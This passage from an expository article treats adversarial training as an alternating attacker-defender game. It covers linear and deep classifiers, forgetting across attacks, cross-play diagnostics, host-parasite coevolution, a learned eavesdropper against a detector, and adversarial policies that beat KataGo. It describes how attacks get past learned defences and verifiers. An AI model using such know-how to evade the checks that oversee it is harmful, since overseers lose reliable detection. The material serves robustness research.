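where $\sigma\ge1$ is an upper bound on the standard deviations and $m$ covers only the weak features. Adding weak features increases $m$ and shrinks the bracket, but the last term shrinks only if $\lambda$ grows. The theorem therefore needs both many non-robust features and strong regularisation.

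The proof uses the fact that a weight that changes sign moves by at least its own size. Under these conditions, the weak features also always make up a fixed share of the total weight, which can't shrink to zero. So the classifier changes by at least a certain amount in every round.

### The equilibrium that alternation misses

The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, in which the adversary uses its full budget on the robust features but moves each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero. In the example, the adversary shifts the non-robust feature by 0.1 instead of 0.3. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the classifier gives it no weight, and the adversary gains nothing by shifting it differently. Balcan and colleagues proved that every pure equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features.

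The full-strength attack does more damage to the current classifier, but it pushes the mean too far, from 0.1 to $-0.2$. This makes the feature informative again in the opposite direction, so the retrained classifier relies on it again. The defender errs by responding only to the latest attack, as in the three-by-three game with a loop beside a safe defence.

The defender can avoid this by choosing weights according to their worst case. For a linear classifier, that means substituting the worst shift into the loss and minimising

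$$\mathbb E\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-y\sum_i w_ix_i+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

In the example, a unit of weight raises the average margin by 0.1 but lowers it by 0.3 under attack, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues call this procedure optimal adversarial training and prove that it gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The procedure requires a formula for the worst shift, and no such formula exists for deep networks.

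One experiment compared alternating training with worst-case training on artificial data with one strong feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones, each with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The perturbation budget was 0.02. After 50 rounds, the classifier from alternating training labelled every unperturbed test example correctly, but an attack within the budget could make it mislabel any of them. The classifier from worst-case training was 70% accurate both with and without attacks, the most the strong feature allows.

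The weak features are tempting because they are very accurate when combined. Their average has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of only about 0.0002, so without an attack it almost never has the wrong sign.

The theorem does not cover this experiment. The budget was exactly twice the feature mean, but the theorem requires more than twice. $\lambda$ was 0.01, and even the sharper version of the condition requires a value above 2. The weights still fluctuated, so the behaviour occurs in more cases than the theorem guarantees.

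Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 8,000 training images and 1,500 test images. With an attack budget of 64/255 of the brightness range, worst-case training produced classifiers that were about 80% accurate under attack by the tenth round, compared with 20% for alternating training. With a budget of 96/255, the figures were about 50% and zero, and at 128/255 both methods failed completely.

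### When attacking has a cost

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a closely related game has no pure equilibrium. As in the linear game, a deterministic classifier faces a deterministic adversary that can move each example a limited distance. Unlike the linear game, this one penalizes the adversary for either the share of examples it moves or the average distance it moves them.

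With a penalty, the adversary moves only the examples it can push across the classifier's boundary. It moves all the positive examples out of the strip just inside the boundary on the positive side, but leaves the negative ones there because the classifier already gets them wrong. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip as negative. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. The same happens with any other boundary, so no classifier is a best response to the best attack on it.

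Without a penalty, the adversary loses nothing by moving every example towards the boundary, including those it can't push across. The two classes then shift towards each other, and the best boundary can stay where it was. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as trivial and the adversary as unrealistic.

The equilibrium in the linear game also depends on the adversary shifting features that the classifier ignores. These shifts gain the adversary nothing directly, but they keep the features useless to the classifier. If shifting them carried any penalty, the adversary would stop, the features' means would return to 0.1, and the classifier would have a reason to use them again. So the two results don't conflict, but an attacker who has to pay for queries or risks detection is closer to the game without an equilibrium.

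Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the game without a penalty has a pure equilibrium under quite general conditions, provided the defender can freely choose which inputs to label positive. Real classifiers are less flexible, and restricting the choice can make the game like matching pennies again, with no pure equilibrium.

An example from Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, makes this clear. All the negative examples sit at 0 on a line, and the positive ones are split equally between −1 and +1. The adversary can move each example by at most 1, and each class makes up half the data. One classifier labels only the left end positive and the other labels only the right end positive. The adversary moves all the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, and chooses a direction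 for the negative ones. The error rates are:

| | Left end positive | Right end positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Move negatives left** | 1 | ½ |
| **Move negatives right** | ½ | 1 |

If the defender chooses between the two classifiers with a fair coin, the error rate is at most ¾, which is the best the defender can do with these two. A classifier that labels everything positive does better, erring half the time whatever the adversary does. Adding it to the table gives the same pattern as the earlier game with a general fix and two narrow patches. Meunier and colleagues also proved that when both sides use mixed strategies, at least an approximate equilibrium exists under mild conditions on the loss.

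Pinot and colleagues use a small drawing of two groups of points to illustrate what retraining does near a boundary. The original classifier is vulnerable to eight attacks. Retraining stops five of them but creates four new ones, so seven remain. Choosing by coin toss between the original classifier and one trained against the attack lowers the average number of successful attacks to 6.5.

Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Against an attack that took the mixing into account, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. The mixture has no certified guarantee, though, and they point out that better attacks have defeated several earlier defences that combined classifiers.

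### Small steps in deep networks

Training rarely takes a deep network all the way to a best response. Standard adversarial training computes a fresh attack for each small batch of examples, then takes one gradient step. Balcan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits suggests that the number of steps between attacks matters a great deal. With one gradient step per round, alternating training was about as robust as worst-case training. One extra step cut its accuracy under attack by 10%, and two extra steps cut it by almost 20%.

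They found this surprising, but it follows from the formulas. At the current weights, the gradient of the loss under the worst attack equals the gradient of the worst-case loss, so one step of alternating training is also one step of worst-case training. The two differ only when the defender keeps adjusting to an attack that is out of date. The non-convergence theorem therefore applies better to a company that collects attacks for months and then retrains its verifier fully on them than to the inner loop of ordinary adversarial training.

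Small steps are safe only if the attack used in training stays close to the worst one. To save computing time, some developers train with an attack that takes a single gradient step. Pan (2026) studied how this fails in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network still resisted the single-step attack.

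Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also tested weights along the straight line between a robust average of recent weights and the weights after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along this line, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

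A defender is barely worse off after losing a defence that the current attack doesn't test, as with the verifier that drifts away from doing both checks. Pan observed only a collapse, but an attacker capable of the stronger attack could then return to it, which would complete a loop.

The average of recent weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan therefore built a training method that resets the network to this average whenever its robustness on held-out images drops. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The reset did not work for plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too.

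### Forgetting

A network can also lose an old defence when its developers retrain it on a new attack. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured it by introducing four attacks on CIFAR-10 one after another. One attack limits the total change to the pixels, one warps the image slightly, one limits the change to each individual pixel, and one alters the colours. The initial training lasted 100 passes through the data, and each later stage used only the newest attack for 10 passes. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, in per cent:

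| Latest training | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel change | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total change** | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| **Warping** | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| **Per-pixel change** | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| **Recolouring** | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

Training on warped images raised accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 54.5%, but lowered accuracy under per-pixel changes from 28.4% to 6.1%. Training on per-pixel changes then reversed both effects. These two versions of the network and these two attacks form a matching-pennies block, because the attacker does better with the attack the network was not just trained on, while the defender does better with the version trained on the attack being used.

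Not every old defence disappeared. Training on per-pixel changes restored the defence against limited total changes to 70.5%, presumably because the two attacks are similar. Dai and colleagues also fixed the order of attacks in advance and never returned to warping, so their data contain the block but not an observed loop.

Dai and colleagues' other results mostly suggest that the network forgot defences it could have kept, rather than that it was too small to resist all the attacks. They measured the share of images the network still classified correctly under whichever of the four attacks worked best on each image. After the last stage, this share was 2.5% when each stage trained on only the newest attack. It was 36.0% when every stage also included the earlier attacks, nearly as high as the 37.4% from training on all four attacks from scratch.

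Keeping the old defences reduced accuracy against the newest attack, per-pixel changes. After the third stage, the network that also trained on earlier attacks was 36.9% accurate under per-pixel changes, compared with 41.6% for the narrowly trained one. Under warping, it was 56.7% accurate, compared with 11.2%. A developer who tested only the newest attack would therefore choose the narrowly trained network, gaining about 5 percentage points against per-pixel changes but losing about 45 against warping.

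Dai and colleagues also reduced forgetting without reusing the old attacks. They added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs, both in the initial training and in the later stages. With this penalty, accuracy under warping after the third stage was 47.3% instead of 11.2%, even though that stage used only per-pixel changes.

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) warns that training only on adversarial examples can also damage performance on the original data, so its retraining set includes original examples too. A verifier damaged this way could raise more false alarms or miss plain mistakes it used to catch.

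Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, found the same gradual weakening in another type of image network, which they trained on three attacks in turn. To counter it, they add a small component, called a router, for each attack, so the system grows with the number of attacks. Each router combines a shared set of specialised modules in its own way. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, their system was 61% to 64% accurate under each of seven attacks, compared with 55% to 58% for the best alternative they tested. But the system has to guess from the image alone which router to use, so an attacker could get past a defence the system still has by making an image that sends it to the wrong router.

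## How to tell a loop from progress, noise or new attacks

In an alternating contest, the attacker's success rate usually rises after the attacker trains and falls after the defender does. This pattern has four possible explanations. The two sides may be looping through the same strategies, or both may be getting steadily better. The attacker may keep finding new kinds of attack, which the defender learns to stop one at a time. Or training may be noisy, so that some rounds happen to produce a strong attacker and others a strong defender.

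To tell these apart, a researcher can save every version of both sides and play every attacker against every defender. The results form a *cross-play matrix*, with one row per saved attacker and one column per saved defender.

### Three matrices behind one zigzag

Suppose that in each round the defender trains against the previous round's attacker, and then the attacker trains against the new defender. For example, attacker 2 trains against defender 2, and defender 3 trains against attacker 2. In all three examples below, the attacker's success rate is 90% after its own turn and 10% after the defender's next turn, so a graph of the success rate looks the same in each.

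The bottom row of each table is for newcomers, fresh attackers like those that researchers train to estimate exploitability. A newcomer trains against one defender for a single round, whereas each saved attacker builds on the training of the one before. The entries are success rates in per cent. Here is a loop:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
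| **Attacker 2** | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| **Attacker 3** | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| **Attacker 4** | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| **Newcomer** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Defender 4 fails against attacker 2, which defender 3 could stop. A defender that fails against an old attacker its predecessor could handle is the mark of a loop. If both sides are making steady progress, the matrix looks like this instead:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
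|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Attacker 2** | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| **Attacker 3** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| **Attacker 4** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Newcomer** | 90 | 60 | 35 | 15 |

Now defender 4 stops all three earlier attackers, and attacker 4 beats every defender. Newcomers do worse against each successive defender because one round of training is no longer enough to catch up.

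With a continuing supply of new attacks, only the bottom row is different:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Attacker 2** | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| **Attacker 3** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| **Attacker 4** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Newcomer** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Each defender stops every attack seen so far, and each new attack gets past all the defenders because none of them has faced it before. Defender 4 stops more attacks than defender 1, but it is just as easy to beat because a new attacker can always find another attack that works.

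You can't distinguish progress from new attacks by testing saved versions against each other, because the results form the same nested matrix in both cases. A developer who tests a verifier only on an archive of old attacks will therefore get an equally good result either way. Testing against newly trained attackers can distinguish the two, but the result depends on how long those attackers train. With enough training, a new attacker could also beat defender 4 in the second table, so it's best to measure success after several different amounts of training.

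### Training the same attacker twice

If training is erratic, the order of the rounds explains little about which attackers beat which defenders. The results depend mostly on how well each attacker's or defender's training happened to go, and two attackers trained against the same defender can differ as much as two from different rounds.

A *retraining control* measures how much success rates vary because of luck in training. The researcher freezes one defender and trains several attackers against it that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. If five such attackers succeed 20%, 35%, 50%, 85% and 90% of the time, a success rate that moves between 30% and 80% from round to round could be due to luck. The researcher can also freeze an attacker and retrain several defenders against it.

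Testing also involves luck, so a success rate measured over 100 attempts has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. More attempts reduce that error, but not the differences between training runs.

The control can show that noise is large enough to explain the swings, but the noise may still hide a real reaction to the opponent. The result also depends on when a researcher measures success. In all three tables, the success rate right after the attacker's turn is always 90%, so a graph of those measurements alone would be flat, even for the loop.

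### Opponents from the past and the future

Biologists face the same problem when they study parasites and hosts that evolve in response to each other. In a *time-shift experiment*, they expose hosts to parasites from the hosts' own time, from earlier and from later. This is possible with organisms that survive in storage, such as frozen bacteria. The parasite is the attacker and the host is the defender, so a time-shift experiment amounts to averaging a cross-play matrix along its diagonals. For the saved versions in the tables above, it gives these success rates:

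| Attacker's round compared with the defender's | Two earlier | One earlier | Same | One later | Two later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| **Progress or new attacks** | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Attackers from one round earlier fail against the current defender whether the game is looping or the defender is making progress, so a test that uses only those attackers can't detect a loop.

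Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, make this point with a simple model. They distinguish between an *arms race*, in which both sides keep accumulating improvements, and *fluctuating selection*, in which common types lose their advantage and rare ones become common in turn. In an arms race, later parasites always do better against a given host population. For fluctuating selection, they assume two types of host and two types of parasite, each of which infects only the matching host. The shares of the types rise and fall in waves of period $T$, and the parasites' wave lags behind the hosts' by a time $\ell$. Parasites sampled $D$ time steps after the hosts then infect a share

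$$W(D)=\frac12+AA'\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(D-\ell)}{T}\right)$$

of them, where $A$ and $A'$ are the heights of the two waves. Infectivity is highest at $D=\ell$, for parasites from slightly in the future, because they have had time to adapt to these hosts. Around $D=0$ the curve rises, just as it does in an arms race. Only samples further apart can reveal that it later turns down.

### Water fleas in pond sediment

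Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) carried out a time-shift experiment on a natural population in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*. Water fleas and a bacterium that infects them leave dormant stages in the mud of a Belgian pond. Decaestecker and colleagues took two cores of this sediment, at most about 39 years old, and cut them into layers that each covered two to four years. They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each layer and exposed them to bacteria from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

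On average, bacteria from the same layer infected 65% of the water fleas, compared with 55% for bacteria from the past and 57% for bacteria from the future. Same-layer bacteria did better than past ones in 10 of the 13 layers tested, and better than future ones in 11. This doesn't fit a simple arms race, in which the future bacteria should have been the most infectious.

The result came mostly from the first core, for which the researchers had three samples of bacteria per layer. With only one sample per layer from the second core, they found no significant effect of time overall. They suspect that differences between individual samples obscured the effect.

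In Gandon and colleagues' model, present-day parasites do best only when the samples are more than $2\ell$ but less than $T-2\ell$ apart, which is possible only if the lag $\ell$ is less than a quarter of the period $T$. The researchers conclude that the bacteria closely followed changes in the water fleas, presumably because the bacteria could evolve faster.

But the experiment never compared layers more than one step apart, so it couldn't show that old bacteria became effective again. Both species could instead have kept moving to new types. Decaestecker and colleagues' simulations did produce repeated rises and falls at longer time shifts, but each simulated species had only four types, so it had to reuse them.

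The pond also showed evidence of steady change. Infectivity showed no trend over the years, but newer bacteria produced more spores and did more harm to the water fleas' fertility. A contest can therefore fluctuate in one respect while one side keeps gaining in another.

### When an arms race runs out

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, reproduce quickly enough for researchers to follow their coevolution in a laboratory. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall and colleagues (2011) let one species of bacterium and one phage evolve together. They measured which phages could infect which bacteria and tracked changes in the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which affects what the phage can infect.

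Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, describe two phases in this contest between bacteria and phages, which lasted about 450 bacterial generations. For the first 200 to 250 generations, the bacteria became resistant to more and more phages, and the phages became able to infect more and more bacteria. Then the ranges of resistance and infection levelled off, and different specialised types became common and then rare in turn.

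Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. Bacteria resist phages by altering surface molecules they also need for other purposes, and phages that can infect a wide range of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. A verifier has the same difficulty once it has reached its limit on checks.

A short experiment could easily miss the second phase. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review, notes that most studies of this kind last less than 30 days. Researchers often move the microbes to fresh medium every two days, which allows about seven bacterial generations between transfers. At that rate, 250 generations take about ten weeks.

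Conditions also affect how soon the fluctuations begin. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (2014), Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues kept six populations with plenty of nutrients and six with few, and transferred them 12 times. For each population, they took 20 phages and 20 bacteria from each of six points in time and tested every phage against every bacterium, a total of 14,400 tests. Five of the six high-nutrient populations showed an arms race, compared with two of the six low-nutrient ones. In three of the low-nutrient populations, the range of phages that the bacteria resisted and the range of bacteria that the phages infected rose and fell with no lasting trend.

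Biologists also use frozen opponents. *Experimental coevolution of species interactions* (Brockhurst and Koskella, 2013) describes experiments that stop one species from evolving by regularly replacing it with its ancestor. Phages changed genetically about twice as fast when the bacteria they faced could evolve as when the bacteria were kept the same, so much of the phages' evolution was a response to changes in the bacteria.

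### A learned eavesdropper and a learned detector

For the quantum eavesdropping contest, Bagunu ran retraining controls on both sides, and found that a frozen opponent made little difference.

The contest takes place on a link that uses the BB84 protocol. The sender encodes each bit with one of two settings chosen at random, the receiver measures it with a randomly chosen setting, and they keep the bits for which their settings match. An eavesdropper has to guess the setting too, and a wrong guess disturbs the signal. Intercepting everything would cause errors in about 25% of the kept bits. A standard detector aborts at an error rate of 11%, so a careful eavesdropper intercepts only part of the traffic. After every 100 transmissions, the sender and receiver publicly announce the error rate, which the eavesdropper can use to decide what to do next.

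In Bagunu's simulation, the eavesdropper gains a point for each correct guess and loses one for each wrong guess. It also gains 2 points for each announcement it survives and loses 50 if the detector catches it. The detector chooses an abort threshold between 8% and 12%. It gains 10 points for catching an eavesdropper and loses 10 for a false alarm, and about half of its training sessions contain no eavesdropper. The two sides train in turn:

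1. An eavesdropper trains against the fixed 11% threshold.
2. Bagunu freezes the eavesdropper and trains a detector against it.
3. Bagunu freezes the detector and trains a new eavesdropper against it from scratch.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

After each turn of 10,000 training sessions, 1,000 test sessions measure how often the detector catches the new eavesdropper. Bagunu first ran five rounds with each combination of three learning rules and three levels of background noise on the link, using five random seeds per combination.

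When background noise caused errors in 1% of transmissions, as on a good link, the final detectors caught only 15% of new eavesdroppers on average. They caught 52% at 3% noise and 93% at 5%. But at 5% noise the fixed threshold had already caught at least 92%, so learning added essentially nothing.

Five rounds are too few to show whether a contest is slowly settling, so Bagunu extended five of the combinations to 20 rounds, again with five seeds each. The swings in the table are standard deviations of the detection rate, in percentage points. The last column is the standard deviation among five eavesdroppers trained against the same frozen detector.

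| Learning rule and noise | Swing, rounds 1–10 | Swing, rounds 11–20 | Lag-one autocorrelation | Frozen detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning, 1%** | 13.4 | 15.8 | −0.02 | 38.6 |
| **Double Q-learning, 1%** | 30.7 | 30.9 | −0.16 | 23.6 |
| **Q-learning, 3%** | 26.5 | 26.6 | −0.27 | 25.4 |
| **SARSA, 3%** | 18.4 | 17.5 | −0.33 | 8.3 |
| **Double Q-learning, 3%** | 27.5 | 27.0 | −0.32 | 35.5 |

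The swings were about as large in the second half as in the first, so the contest was not settling down. Testing error is too small to explain them, since 1,000 sessions give a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

*Lag-one autocorrelation* measures whether a high value tends to precede another high value or a low one. If $x_t$ is the detection rate in round $t$ and $\bar x$ is the average over $n$ rounds, it is

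$$\rho_1=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(x_t-\bar x)(x_{t+1}-\bar x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar x)^2}.$$

Regular alternation between high and low gives a value close to −1. Twenty independent random numbers give about −0.05 on average, and the mean over five such runs has a standard error of about 0.10. The values at 3% noise are therefore too negative to be easily explained by chance. Rounds that favoured the detector tended to come before rounds that favoured the eavesdropper. At 1% noise, the values look like those of independent random draws.

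Bagunu also counted how often the detection rate changed direction. A perfectly alternating sequence would change direction at every step, but a random one does so about two-thirds of the time, so a jagged graph is weak evidence of a loop. The detection rate changed direction between 58% and 78% of the time, which is within the range expected from chance.

The frozen-detector control suggests that most of the movement comes from variation between training runs. In three of the five combinations, new eavesdroppers trained against one unchanging detector differed about as much as those from successive rounds, or more. For Double Q-learning at 1% noise, the spread was somewhat smaller than the swings. The gap was clearest for SARSA at 3% noise, where the spread was 8.3 points and the swings were about 18. Some of those swings may have come from real changes in the detector, but five retrained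 eavesdroppers are too few to tell. If detection rates follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 8.3 points could reflect a true spread anywhere from 5 to 24.

Bagunu tested whether the detector had settled while chance in training moved only the eavesdropper. The test compared successive detectors' decisions in situations where the choice of threshold mattered. This excluded error rates below 8%, for example, where every available threshold lets the transmission continue. Between 18% and 39% of the decisions changed from one round to the next. Detectors retrained against a single frozen eavesdropper disagreed with each other on 19% to 60% of decisions, so the detector's movement also looked like training noise.

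Bagunu concludes that the contest doesn't settle, because the swings don't shrink. He declines to call it a regular cycle, because the order of the swings is at most weakly predictable and retraining against an unchanging opponent produces swings of similar size. The conclusion that the contest doesn't settle is weak. The swings would also never shrink if each round were an independent draw from the same set of possible outcomes, even if the game had a stable solution that the training method was too erratic to find. Bagunu acknowledges that the alternating procedure may be responsible, and that the detector's crude training signal may contribute.

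The measurements could also have missed a real loop. Bagunu always measured the detection rate after the eavesdropper's turn, when a pure matching-pennies loop would look flat. Such a loop would pass Bagunu's test for a settled run, which requires the rate to vary by less than 5 points over the last three rounds. Lag-one autocorrelation doesn't detect every cycle either, because it is about −0.5 for a cycle that repeats every three rounds but about zero for a smooth wave that repeats every four.

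Bagunu suggests that the weak alternation at 3% noise may occur because whichever side last adapted to the public error rate has a temporary advantage. This would explain why the detection rate might fall after the eavesdropper's turn and rise after the detector's. It doesn't explain the alternation between rounds, because the eavesdropper had always moved last when Bagunu took those measurements. Good detectors must have tended to follow bad ones for some other reason.

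Playing each detector against eavesdroppers from several rounds earlier would test for a loop directly. Bagunu reports only how each new detector did against the eavesdropper it had trained on and the next one, which trained against it. At 3% noise, new detectors caught the earlier eavesdropper more often on average, but the difference varied widely between rounds and runs.

### Missing strategies and false reversals

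Even a complete cross-play matrix covers only the strategies found so far. A missing strategy may complete a cycle, as scissors would for someone who had seen only rock and paper. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions about a whole game from a finite sample without further assumptions.

One new attack can turn a ladder into a loop. Suppose someone finds an attack that beats defender 4 in the progress table but fails against defender 1. Attacker 1 beats defender 1 but fails against defender 4, so these two attacks and two defenders form a matching-pennies block. In a ladder with four defenders, a new attack keeps the matrix nested only if it beats no defender, only the first, the first two, the first three, or all four. Those are five of the 16 possible combinations of defenders it might beat. With ten defenders, only 11 of the 1,024 combinations keep the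 matrix nested. These fractions are not probabilities, because real attacks don't beat defenders at random.

A single well-measured block therefore proves that a game contains a loop, but failing to find one in a sample doesn't prove that the game has none. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest looking for missing strategies by training against random mixtures of opponents. Even then, finding no loop is weak evidence unless the search was thorough.

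Small samples cause the opposite mistake. Suppose one attack has a true success rate of 55% against a defender and another has a rate of 45%. With 50 attempts each, the weaker attack will look better about one time in six. With 500 each, that happens less than once in a thousand.

Large matrices make false loops more likely because they contain more blocks that could look like one by chance. A matrix of 20 attackers and 20 defenders has 36,100 two-by-two blocks. If chance made one block in a thousand look like matching pennies, there would be about 36 false loops. A researcher who finds a block that looks like a loop should therefore play its four pairings again and judge the loop only by the new results. To claim that training tends to produce such loops, the researcher would also have to repeat the whole contest with new seeds, because replaying the same saved versions can't show whether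 the loop was a fluke of one training run.

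## What trained attackers and defenders have shown

The best-documented cycle involving a superhuman program comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Those programs won almost every game against it, but a beginner could beat them.

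### A novice completes the cycle

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

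The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game by inducing KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this patched version and got a second adversary with a different attack. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% against the same program with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched KataGo with ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games.

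The second adversary uses a method now known as the *cyclic attack*. It induces KataGo to build a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, then surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and detects the danger too late. The attack is named after the loop of stones, not after a non-transitive cycle of strategies, although this adversary is also part of such a cycle.

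One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the strongest version of each adversary. The games against the first were one-sided, and the novice won the two published games against the second by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The second adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. So the novice beats the adversaries, the adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. The adversaries were at a disadvantage in these games because they chose their moves as if they were playing KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped the adversaries much.

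With KataGo and the novice as defenders, and a human professional as a second attacker, the results form a matching-pennies block:

| | KataGo | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclic adversary** | +1 | −1 |
| **Human professional** | −1 | +1 |

No developer would respond to the adversary by replacing KataGo with a novice, so training would not follow this loop. But a similar block exists among versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested the second adversary at many stages of its training against an early KataGo network and the newest one, both without search. At first, the adversary did well against the early network but not against the newest. Later it beat the newest network every time, but its win rate against the early one had fallen. A developer who cared only about the latest adversary would therefore go back to the early network. An expert who reviewed the games suggested that this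 network, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and that some of them happen to save the group under attack.

Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the claim that cycling fades at the highest levels of play. It does show that a superhuman program can belong to a cycle. However, KataGo is the only strong all-round player of the three, so the result doesn't show that strong all-round players form cycles among themselves.

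### KataGo after training on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but adversaries with further training kept finding ways through. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest until May 2024. In the table, "retrained" means that the researchers trained an existing cyclic adversary further against the network in that row:

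| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022, before the defence** | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| **May 2023** | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| **May 2023** | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| **December 2023** | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| **December 2023** | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| **May 2024** | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developers added positions from this attack and from the 65% adversary to KataGo's training in February 2024. The next adversary nevertheless beat the May 2024 network in most games by building a larger, oblong version of the cyclic shape.

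The defence made KataGo harder to beat, since none of the retrained adversaries matched the original's 97% win rate. They probably still play poor Go, because they continue the original's training and keep its style, but only the two adversaries from 2023 played against amateurs.

The table alone is consistent with either a loop or a supply of new variants. In a loop, some adversary that KataGo had learned to stop would start winning again against a later network. The original adversary has shown no sign of this, as it never beat the defended network in Tseng and colleagues' tests. To rule out a loop among the later variants, researchers would have to play each retrained adversary against every later network. They would also have to test each new network against fresh adversaries with equal amounts of training.

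### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues ran both of these tests in a separate experiment, where they controlled the training of both sides. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and alternated for nine rounds:

1. The defender trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.
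2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the new defender until it won most games or used up its computing budget.

They then played every adversary against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. Each adversary usually beat the defender it had trained against and all earlier defenders. These results form a ladder, with no sign of old attacks becoming effective again.

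The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were exceptions to the staircase pattern and did rather badly against their own defenders. Because the ninth adversary beat all three of those defenders, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, not that the defenders were unusually strong. Without the full matrix, the adversaries' poor results would have looked like successful defence.

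Newly trained adversaries helped to show whether this was steady progress or whether new attacks would keep appearing. The ninth defender had beaten the first eight adversaries, but a new adversary with no access to the intermediate defenders beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Its win rate at 256 visits passed 60% sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. With little search, nine rounds of defence had not made KataGo noticeably harder to exploit.

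When the defender had more search, at 4,096 visits, the same newcomer won only 4% of games and had stopped improving. A second newcomer, which started from the original cyclic adversary, also failed against a defender with a lot of search. The ninth adversary of the main series won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits, so the training it had inherited from earlier rounds helped it a great deal. At this level of search, the contest looks more like progress on both sides than a cycle.

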